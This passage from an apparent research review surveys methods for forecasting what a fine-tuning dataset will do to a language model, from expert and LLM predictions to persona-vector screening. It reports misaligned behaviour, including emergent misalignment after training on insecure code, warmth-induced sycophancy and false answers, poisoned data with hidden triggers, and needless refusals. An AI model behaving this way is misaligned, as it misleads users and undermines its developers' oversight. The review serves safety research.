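A dataset can also teach a model the intended trait and an unwanted one with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbot's answers rewritten in a warmer style, with the same content. The dataset had only 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

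All five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, became warmer after training on the rewritten conversations, but they also made more mistakes. The chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

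Training the same way on answers rewritten in a cold, concise style did not have this effect. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

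Ibrahim and colleagues expected a loss of accuracy, although someone who checked the rewritten answers for factual errors would probably have predicted only a change of tone. They knew from research on human communication that people often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others to seem warm. They reasoned that warmth and this reluctance to be blunt would occur together in the human writing that models learn from, and that training a model to be warm would strengthen the reluctance too. This is the only case here in which the researchers give a specific reason from outside the dataset for expecting the side effect. Their forecast required some knowledge of what the target model had already learned, but they did not need to train a copy of it first.

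### Who expected emergent misalignment

In the expert survey mentioned earlier, Evans and his colleagues asked AI researchers and AI safety researchers whether they could predict the insecure-code result before it was released, without telling them that it had been surprising. Evans told AXRP and 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not expect it. He also knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

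Withholding the fact that the result was surprising was sensible, because people who know that a result is strange will guess strange things. But Evans called it "a little survey", and his descriptions omit the number of people, the exact questions and the spread of answers. The form of the question matters a great deal. Hardly anyone would have mentioned praise for Nazis in response to an open question about what the model would do. Someone asked for the probability that the model would become more harmful outside coding might have said 5% or 30%, and those answers would imply very different degrees of surprise. The survey is good evidence that the result was not common knowledge in the field, but it can't show how well experts forecast fine-tuning results in general.

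Some people in AI safety replied that this kind of result had been foreseeable, though not its details. They had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, and thought the only safe prediction was that developers would not get exactly what they wanted. They saw emergent misalignment as another example of this and expected other kinds of failure to follow.

Others answered that the details were informative. Earlier discussions had often imagined misaligned AI with alien, inscrutable goals, but these models behaved more like cartoon villains, which suggests that they were drawing on human characters in their pretraining data. The first group thought this was too much to conclude from one example, since the next failure might look quite different.

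Expecting every dataset to have strange effects is useful for deciding how widely to test a model, but much less useful for choosing data, because it doesn't rank one dataset above another. Someone with this expectation would have given the same warning about the insecure code, the secure code and the code that users had asked for, but only the first produced much misalignment.

### Why the record cannot give a rate

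These cases are not evidence that fine-tuning usually has unexpected results, because researchers are much more likely to write about a surprising result than an expected one. Suppose that 1,000 teams each fine-tune a model, and 20 of them get a result that would surprise a careful reader of their data. If half of those 20 publish, and one in a hundred of the other teams do, the literature will contain ten surprising results and about ten expected ones, so about half of the published results will be surprising even though the true rate is 2%.

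Selection also happens within a study. Evans told AXRP that his team had picked some of the more colourful answers for the figures, although they put a much larger set online. The hand-picked questions in the previous section are another example.

Murray and colleagues searched for failures deliberately, so their results need particular care. Their search program, SURF, starts with a description of a fault, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It combines random features of prompts, has a language model write prompts with those features, and scores the target model's answers from 0 to 100 for the fault. It then repeats the process, favouring the features that appeared in the highest-scoring cases. With the usual settings, fifteen parallel searches try roughly 27,000 to 81,000 prompts in total, and the researchers examined the top 75.

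In the search for prompts that make a model wrongly contradict the user, 52% of the 75 prompts found for Claude Haiku 4.5 did so. In a separate search for needless refusals, all 75 produced one. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 9% and 1%. These percentages measure how easily the search found failures in each model, and are almost no guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one. When Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts and sampled many more answers, the fault generally recurred in tens of percent of the answers.

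The controls in these studies mostly turned out as a careful reader would expect, which is some evidence that generalisation can be predicted. GPT-4o trained on secure code stayed almost entirely aligned, training on numbers from a helpful model had almost no effect, and training on cold answers did not cause a consistent loss of accuracy. But researchers choose controls because they expect little to happen, so these are not a fair sample of training runs either.

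Some surprises are also missing from the record because nobody looked for them. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. A model trained on insecure code had rated itself as poorly aligned, so Betley, curious, asked it some unrelated questions. Evans told AXRP that nobody had noticed the effect before November 2024, although he thought it would not have been hard to discover. The true rate of surprises could therefore be higher or lower than the literature suggests.

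Datasets chosen without regard to their results would give a better estimate. Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to this, but it includes flawed datasets on purpose. An increase is also a surprise only if somebody had forecast otherwise, so measuring the rate of surprises requires collecting forecasts before the runs and counting how many were wrong.

### What the cases have in common

In nearly all these cases, the obvious forecast would have been right for inputs like the training data. The models wrote insecure code, rejected false claims about inventions and became warmer. The mistakes were about how far the behaviour would spread and what would trigger it. Murray and colleagues observe that post-training data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows the full boundary of when it should. The trained model will have some boundary anyway, and a person reading the data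 tends to assume a common-sense one without noticing that the examples leave it open.

The information that would have improved the forecast was often absent from any single example.

| Data | What one example looks like | What the forecaster also needed to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | a coding answer with a flaw | whether the user had asked for the flaw |
| Biographical facts | a harmless personal taste | who fits all the facts, and what the model knows about him |
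| Numbers from an owl-loving model | a meaningless sequence | which model wrote it, and whether the target model is related |
| Questions about inventions | a correct denial | the lack of similar questions about real inventions |
| Formal coding requests | a normal coding task | how rarely formal wording appears in the other data |
| Warm answers | a kind and accurate reply | how warmth and candour go together in human writing |

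A person with enough time could have discovered some of this by reading the dataset as a whole and asking what was missing from it. They would also have needed to know something about the target model to anticipate the effect of the biographical facts or the warm answers. Even an expert on the target model would have found no sign of the effect in the owl numbers, and could only have been suspicious of where the data came from.

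The amount of unusual data is also a poor guide to its effect. Betley and colleagues cite work from OpenAI in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixture before emergent misalignment appeared. Tülu 3 learned to credit Ai2 with other models from about one in 4,000 of its training examples. The poisoned seafood recipes were a small part of their dataset, and the model trained on it seemed normal until someone mentioned the sea. A forecaster who learns that only 1% of a candidate dataset is odd still has to work out what the model could learn from that 1%, and which questions would reveal it.

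## Asking people and language models what the data will do

The forecasting method that needs the fewest resources is to show a person or a language model a sample of the candidate dataset and ask what a model trained on it will do. This requires neither a training run nor access to the target model's weights.

People are not very good at predicting how a dataset will change a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning researchers on 64 datasets that change a model's behaviour on subjects the data does not cover. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the dataset causes, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same datasets, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Some of the datasets have more surprising effects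 than others, so both scores would change with a different mix, and the gap between them is more informative. It suggests that a developer who has to choose between the two should probably ask a language model.

### Asking for a probability

AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, requires a harder prediction: how likely one failure mode is to increase in one model. The simplest method is to give a language model one long prompt. The prompt contains ten sample test questions that define the failure mode, 100 rows of the dataset, the target model's current failure rate and an explanation of what counts as an increase. The language model replies with only a percentage.

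Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models to predict what training on a dataset would do. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, where guessing scores 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. On balanced accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. All 17 models had a lower AUROC than a simple baseline that ignores the dataset and gives each failure mode its base rate from earlier runs, which scored 0.713.

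Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 questions about two of the datasets, showing them between 50 and 350 rows. Both models had their best Brier scores with 100 rows and did slightly worse with more.

Frontier models do badly on AlignmentForecastBench even though one of them scored 86% in the study by Ye and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues used datasets with a known side effect, and the model only had to identify it. On AlignmentForecastBench there is usually no increase, and the forecaster has to judge whether the data will affect a particular model strongly enough to move it past a threshold. Language models may be better at predicting the direction of a dataset's effect than its size.

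Researchers can also ask the target model how training would change it, since it might have private knowledge of this. Chen and colleagues gave each of the five target models the same prompt, and their forecasts scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. These models are weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may be bad at forecasting in general. A fairer test of self-knowledge would compare a model's forecasts about itself with an equally capable model's forecasts about it.

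*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own behaviour made them much better at it, but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. On one test, DiscrimEval, the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of the trained model's behaviour, so some of the apparent self-knowledge came from the model becoming more typical. Self-prediction did not improve consistently on tests of capability or sycophancy.

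### Dividing the forecast into parts

Chen and colleagues got much better results from a system they call the decomposed forecaster, which uses language models to read the data and a small statistical formula to calculate the final probability.

The first language model, GPT-5, acts as an auditor. It can draw random rows, search for a phrase, count keywords, check text lengths or read the whole dataset, and it usually samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows. It then writes a report of at most 200 words that describes any patterns that could teach bad behaviour and estimates how common each one is. It also looks for triggers, which are words or topics that switch bad behaviour on. In its report on a dataset of flattering business advice, it estimated that 98–100% of the answers agreed with the user's assumptions and that 60–70% gave hedged approval to risky or dubious tactics. It found no trigger.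 The auditor works without information about the target model or the failure mode, so the same report is used for every forecast about that dataset.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the report, some raw rows and the definition of one failure mode. It rates from 0 to 100 how coherent and deliberate the data's push towards that failure mode is. A dataset full of random mistakes should get a low rating, and one in which the assistant consistently flatters the user should get a high rating for sycophancy. The coherence score, $\gamma$, is the average of five ratings.

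The reader does this for all 16 failure modes, and the highest coherence score becomes the breadth score, $B$. A single high score can indicate breadth because a dataset that strongly encourages one kind of misbehaviour tends to increase others as well. $B$ correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased after training.

The other two inputs don't require anyone to read the dataset. The base rate $\alpha$ is how often the failure mode increased in earlier training runs on other data, and $b$ is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer. A logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability:

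$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

Each input is measured in standard deviations above its average. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to the benchmark's training results. If all four inputs are average, $z$ is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If both reading scores are one standard deviation below average, the forecast falls to 2%. If both are one standard deviation above, it rises to 48%, and if the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, it rises to 71%.

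Since $B$ is the highest of the $\gamma$ scores, the two are strongly correlated (0.97), and the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. The minus sign in front of $\gamma$ therefore doesn't mean that a coherent push towards a failure mode makes that failure less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed $\gamma$ and refitted the formula, AUROC hardly changed.

They also tried replacing the logistic regression with more flexible models. Some of these did better on new datasets with familiar target models, with AUROC up to 0.95 compared with 0.92 for the logistic regression. They did worse on the stronger target models in the test set (0.74–0.77 compared with 0.79), which is the more relevant result for a developer forecasting for a new and more capable model.

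### How well the decomposed forecaster did

On the test set, the decomposed forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801, a balanced accuracy of 69.7% and a Brier score of 0.134. On all three measures, it did better than every other method Chen and colleagues tested.

| Forecaster | What it uses | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | overall base rate | 0.500 | 0.172 |
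| Base rate of each failure mode | results of earlier runs | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, not trained to forecast | 100 rows | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 100 rows | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 100 rows | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four numbers | 100 rows, $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $B$ and $b$ | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $B$ and $b$ | 0.801 | 0.134 |

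The fair baseline for the decomposed forecaster is to predict the base rate of each failure mode. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.134 is about 12% lower than that baseline's 0.153. This is a modest improvement for a system that needs two language models to read every dataset.

When Chen and colleagues put the same four numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, it ranked the runs almost as well as the regression did. However, its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than always answering 22% would get. One of the four numbers was the failure mode's base rate, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a better Brier score if it had copied that number as its answer.

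The set-up may explain part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the numerical threshold for an increase, whereas the regression learned from results that already reflect it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test giving the model the threshold. A developer with some past results could also correct a language model's forecasts by checking, for example, how often the outcomes it gives a 60% chance actually happen.

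Fine-tuning Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, on the outcomes of past runs raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. A second version, trained on the model's own written reasoning from attempts that had led to a good forecast, was no better at ranking than the untrained model. This is not quite a fair test of training on reasoning, because the untrained model rarely predicted increases. It produced usable reasoning for 87% of the runs without an increase but only 34% of those with one, so increases were underrepresented in the training set.

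The prompted frontier models improved much more when given results from weaker models trained on the same dataset. AUROC for the three models tested rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. But this method requires training the weaker models on the candidate dataset, and it still scores below the decomposed forecaster, which needs no such runs.

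### What reading the dataset adds

Chen and colleagues removed the inputs one at a time to see which ones mattered. For these comparisons they fitted the formula to slightly less data, and the full version had an AUROC of 0.797. The AUROC fell to 0.655 without the base rate and to 0.736 without either of the reading scores. On these figures, knowing which failure modes are common improves the predictions more than reading the dataset does.

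That conclusion would mislead a developer who wants to know which of several datasets will make a model deceptive. The base rate of deception is the same for all of them, so when Chen and colleagues calculated AUROC within each failure mode, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5. Adding the target model's existing failure rate raised the AUROC to 0.700, and then adding the reading scores raised it to about 0.800.

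Within a single dataset, the reading scores made almost no difference. A forecaster with only the base rate and the model's existing failure rate scored 0.841, and the version that also read the data scored 0.842. Chen and colleagues conclude that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and does little to predict how a particular model will respond. Three of its four inputs are the same for every target model, and the fourth has a weak effect.

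In an analysis of the training runs, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from the combination of model and dataset, beyond what each contributed separately. Some of that is measurement noise, but the rest comes from cases where one model picks up a behaviour from data that leaves another unaffected. When Chen and colleagues randomly split the models and datasets into training and test sets 200 times, the forecaster's AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.90.

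The benchmark is also fairly easy for a forecaster that works by sampling. In the flawed test datasets, at least 10% of the rows are bad, so an auditor who reads 150 rows will see many bad ones. If only ten rows in 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them about one time in five. For the owl-loving model's number sequences, a sample of any size would be useless.

### Predicting research results in general

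*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models predict the results of AI experiments much better when they learn from past outcomes. The researchers gave models two research ideas, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took 1,585 test pairs from conference papers, making sure that at least one idea in each pair was newer than GPT-4.1's training data.

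Frontier models without fine-tuning scored about 50%, even with a tool that searched older papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. The scores without fine-tuning may slightly understate the models' ability, because Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that always picked the first idea would have scored zero.

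Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave 45 of the pairs to groups of five. The experts' majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. The human score rose to 60% when they counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact. The system scored 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have leaked into its training data.

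As with Inkling, training on the model's own reasoning didn't help. GPT-4.1 scored about 48% after training on explanations that had led it to correct answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model barely better than chance often reaches the right answer for bad reasons, and then learns those reasons.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments, some of them on post-training. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. This could help more than switching to a different model or having the model reason for longer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare research ideas matched or beat frontier models. Both papers study how well methods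 work rather than what side effects they have, so they are only indirect evidence about generalisation. Still, a company that keeps good records of its own training runs may forecast better than an outsider with a more capable model.

Relevant facts can also make a forecast worse if a model overreacts to them. In the study of training-loss forecasts by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 predicted fine-tuning runs less accurately when it had a full description of the run than when it saw only the start of the loss curve. Most of the drop in accuracy came from runs that made several passes over the same data. In one such run, the loss was 0.625 when the forecast began and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 0.535 from the curve alone, but 0.210 once it knew that the run made ten passes over the data.

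Its explanations usually mentioned memorisation or overfitting, which are reasonable to expect from repeated passes. It predicted the right direction but greatly overestimated the size of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its forecast for the same reason, but only from 0.589 to 0.529, which was almost exactly right.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

A forecaster can also try to imitate training by putting rows from the candidate dataset into the target model's prompt, as if they were earlier exchanges, and then asking a new question. The model's answer serves as a forecast of what it would say after fine-tuning. This method relies on in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt affect the model's answers without changing its weights. It takes only a few calls to the model and gives the forecaster full answers to read.

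In-context learning and fine-tuning often produce the same behaviour on inputs like the examples, since a model can learn a format or a task either way. On other inputs the results can differ sharply, and the best-studied difference concerns facts. A model fine-tuned on the statement that a fictional person directed a certain film may be unable to name that person when asked who directed it. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes a small version of GPT-3 that learned to give the name after the description 99.9% of the time but never gave the description after the name. When the same kind of fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of almost every size reversed it without a mistake.

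In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning more systematically, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. On the fictional celebrities, the model was nearly perfect with the data in context, but after fine-tuning it got almost none right, far worse than guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had been answers in its training data.

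For the other tests, Lampinen and colleagues used invented words so the model could not rely on its earlier training. One dataset contained statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. In-context learning was better here too, but by a smaller margin. It was much better on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements to reach a third.

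The gap narrowed when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced every meaningful word with nonsense and wrote short encyclopedia-style articles about them. A model fine-tuned on these articles could reverse some of the facts, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusion. When the only fact in the data about a category was which larger category it belonged to, in-context learning had little advantage.

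A forecaster who relies on in-context answers will therefore tend to overestimate how flexibly a model can use facts from its training data. Prompt length also limits this method in practice. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of their largest datasets in the prompt, partly because longer prompts confused the model.

### Emergent misalignment in context

The concern with emergent misalignment has been that in-context learning may not reveal it. Tianyi Qiu, who ran a forecasting project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, started from the view that emergent misalignment and some forms of subliminal learning appear after fine-tuning but not in context. If so, a developer who tested insecure code by putting samples in a prompt would see a well-behaved model and wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

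Afonin and others (2026) later found some emergent misalignment in context and explained it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why the misalignment appears with some prompts and not others.

In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports, followed by a question from a set of 64 like those used to test fine-tuned models. One version of the prompt presented the advice as earlier questions and answers, and another presented it as documents for the model to consult. The question-and-answer version produced about 30 percentage points more misaligned answers for both subjects. With the documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

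Some of the 64 questions are about money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 35 that are not close to either. The rates were nearly the same as on the full set, at 28.6% against 1.1% for financial advice and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. The model was therefore doing more than giving bad advice on the same subject.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues showed the financial advice as a log of an assistant's answers, 3.9% of the new answers were misaligned. Adding a request to carry on in the same way raised this to 52.3%. The same request raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68%. The gap between the two versions of the prompt was smaller for Grok 4.1, at about 11 points for financial advice, and several other frontier and open-weight models showed no gap.

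So the claim that emergent misalignment does not occur in context is too strong, but the newer results do not make in-context learning a reliable forecast of fine-tuning. The same eight pieces of advice produced misalignment rates from 0% to 68%, depending on the wording around them. A forecaster would need to know which wording best imitates fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues can't show because they varied only the prompts. Someone could look for a suitable wording by comparing the results of different prompts with the known behaviour of fine-tuned models. The models that showed no gap are a further problem, since a model that resists bad examples in its prompt may still learn from them in training.

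Prompting a model to play a villain might give a rough idea of the kind of answer to expect after fine-tuning on harmful data, but it would be a poor guide to which questions will produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared such prompting with fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model had represented as similar to the training data, and better on more distant ones. Models prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

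### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuned answers

Qiu's project tried to correct the mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning by training the model to make better predictions from examples. This is meta-training because the model learns from the results of many other training runs.

The main experiment used 100 subjects on which people ask for advice, such as careers, education and finance. Each subject had a dataset of slightly evil advice, modelled on the data used to study emergent misalignment. In one step of the meta-training, Qiu fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad career advice and asked it how much to invest. Its answer was to put everything into the stock market. Qiu then put a few samples of the career advice in the original model's prompt and asked it the same question. At first it might refuse to give unethical advice. The training software then adjusted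 the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more likely.

Qiu set aside half of the subjects and paired each of the other 50 with all 50, including itself, to give 2,500 combinations of training subject and question subject. After meta-training on these, the model could predict answers for combinations in which the training subject, the question subject or both were new, using a few samples and no further fine-tuning.

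Qiu scored the predictions by having a language model rate how evil each predicted answer and each real answer was, from 0 to 100. The error was the typical difference between the two ratings. Qiu compared the meta-trained model with the untrained model given the same examples, and with two baselines made from the real answers of fine-tuned models. One baseline used only the question's subject, and the other used only the training data. A forecaster has to beat both baselines to show that it has learned how a particular dataset affects answers to a particular kind of question.

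With Qwen3-4B-Base, meta-training beat all three baselines on every type of new combination. Only the real answers themselves did better. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base, which is about an eighth of the size, meta-training lost to both baselines made from real answers, largely because its predictions were badly calibrated. When Qiu measured correlation instead of error, meta-training with the smaller model beat the baseline that ignored the question subject but not the one that ignored the training data.

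The negative result is less informative than it looks, because there was very little for a forecaster to predict with the small model. The baseline that ignored the training data was almost perfect for that model, which means the choice of training subject hardly affected its answers. The two models also come from different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the only reason their results differ.

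The effects of training on evil advice are also fairly easy to predict, since a person who has heard of emergent misalignment could guess that a model trained on bad career advice will give bad financial advice. Qiu therefore tried a second group of subjects, trivial beliefs and preferences with no obvious connection. Meta-training worked well on these too, with the larger Qwen3-14B, but the effects were still partly guessable. For example, a model trained to say that its dream job was to be an artist also said that it handled stress with creative activities.

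One test used a subject further from those in meta-training. A copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained to answer questions about places using the old German names of cities that are now in Poland, such as Danzig. Afterwards, it named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that is overly aggressive. The untrained model, given examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia, and the meta-trained model named Belgium and Montenegro. A person might have done better than either, since the old names bring the Second World War to mind.

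The drift that *Strangers to Themselves* describes matters less here than it might seem. Meta-training changes the model that makes the predictions, but that model has to predict the answers of fine-tuned copies of the original. Its forecasts are therefore still about the right model, provided that the developer goes on to train the original. The larger drawback is the first set of fine-tuning runs, which a developer would probably have to repeat for each new target model. After those runs, testing each new dataset takes very little compute.

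Qiu also wanted to test the method on results that people find hard to predict. The candidates included reversed facts, 50 historical figures described only by harmless details, and nine cases of strange generalisation published by Betley and colleagues. None of these produced a surprising effect in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the meta-trained model had nothing to predict. Qiu suspects that the models were too small, since Betley and colleagues had used much larger ones. A better test may now be possible, because Ye and colleagues have published 6,575 datasets with side effects, which they found by fine-tuning a model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

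## Reading the untrained model's activations on the data

A forecaster who has the target model's weights can run the candidate dataset through the untrained model and record its activations, which takes much less computation than training. For example, a reader would find nothing about owls in number sequences generated by a model with a preference for owls, but the target model may still process them differently from ordinary number sequences.

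A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Researchers treat each hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they can measure how far apart the hidden states of two texts are and in which direction they differ.

Wang and colleagues searched these hidden states for biases that readers could not see in the text. They built datasets meant to give a model a favourite, such as pandas, Ronald Reagan or New York City, and had people and language models remove any example that seemed related to it. The remaining examples included number sequences and a request for a rhyme scheme, answered with "AAB".

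They then used a technique called the logit lens to compare 200 biased examples from the New York dataset with 200 ordinary ones. The logit lens converts a hidden state from any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At the second token of the text, the probability of "New York City" was about the same in both sets. Further into the text, it was higher in the biased examples. The model's activations therefore contained a trace of the city that the screening had missed.

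GPT-4o found no bias when it read the examples, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs of admiration for Reagan. This comparison is a little unfair to methods that read the examples, because the screening had already removed whatever a reader would notice.

### Persona vectors

Activations can show how strongly a dataset expresses a known trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that separate answers showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from answers that do not.

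To extract one, researchers collect two answers to each of many questions, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. They run all the answers through the model and subtract the averages:

$$v_\ell = \bar{a}_\ell(\text{answers with the trait}) - \bar{a}_\ell(\text{opposite answers})$$

Here $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$. This gives one candidate vector per layer. The researchers add each candidate to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and keep the one that brings out the trait most strongly.

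The projection difference applies this vector to a candidate dataset. For each prompt $x_i$, it compares the dataset's answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the untrained model gives by itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(a_\ell(x_i,y_i)-a_\ell(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the sycophancy vector were (3, 4), which has length 5. A dataset answer with activation (2, 3) has a projection of (6 + 12) / 5 = 3.6, and the model's own answer, with activation (1, 1), has a projection of (3 + 4) / 5 = 1.4. The difference is 2.2, so training on the dataset answer should make the model more sycophantic. We subtract the projection of the model's own answer because some prompts lead almost any model to flatter, and training on answers no more flattering than the model's own should have little effect.

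*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence from the original paper, in which Runjin Chen and her co-authors found a strong correlation between how far training moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. That movement can only be measured after training, but they also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets beforehand.

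Villegas-Suarez and her co-authors then tested this kind of screening. They wrote wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level. They also ran every dataset through the untrained model and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors. In all four subjects, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness. The share of misaligned answers after training rose too, from 4% for the model trained on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% for the one trained on the worst. Ranking the mathematics datasets by these projections would have roughly predicted their order of misalignment.

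The same vectors failed in a harder test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed and, for each one, made two datasets that contradicted it. To make the first, they told a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. To make the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and what had followed from it. They deleted these instructions before training, so the target model saw only the resulting conversations. Models trained on the first kind of data became more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

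Both kinds of false data had higher projections than matching true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their projections were similar to each other on every trait. The vectors therefore distinguished false data from true data, but not the more harmful version from the less harmful one. Filters that read the text did worse. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although both flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison.

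Misalignment in this test correlated most strongly with how much the model still believed the true fact after training (0.96 for the first kind of data), which a forecaster can't know beforehand. In the experiment with graded errors, however, a simple measurement on the untrained model also predicted misalignment well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the wrong answers compared with the right ones. The lower this relative probability, the more misaligned the model became after training on the wrong answers. The correlation was above 0.8 in each subject, though each subject had only a handful of datasets. This measurement could not have separated the two versions of a false fact, because the untrained model's belief in the fact is the same for both.

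A persona vector may also measure more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that these vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a dataset with a high projection on one trait might also change how often the model refuses requests. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure could not extract some vectors, and the researchers had to transfer one from a related model that had already been fine-tuned. A forecaster could have this problem with the traits that safety training suppresses.

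Directions found in an earlier version of a model seem to remain useful after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from checkpoints of OLMo 3 during pretraining and added them to the finished instruction-tuned model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no statistically significant effect, but those from 2.97 trillion onwards clearly shifted the model's answers. This supports measuring traits before fine-tuning.

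### Adding the dataset's average to the model

Persona vectors require a forecaster to write examples of each trait. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which uses the dataset itself as the vector. They run each of the $n$ examples through the untrained model, take the hidden state of its last token at every layer, and average:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

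They then ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the average to its activations $a^{(\ell)}$ as it answers:

$$\tilde{a}^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, h^{(\ell)}$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The share of answers that name the panda is the forecast of how often the model will name it after training.

The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed.

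| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | +12.6 | +89.0 |
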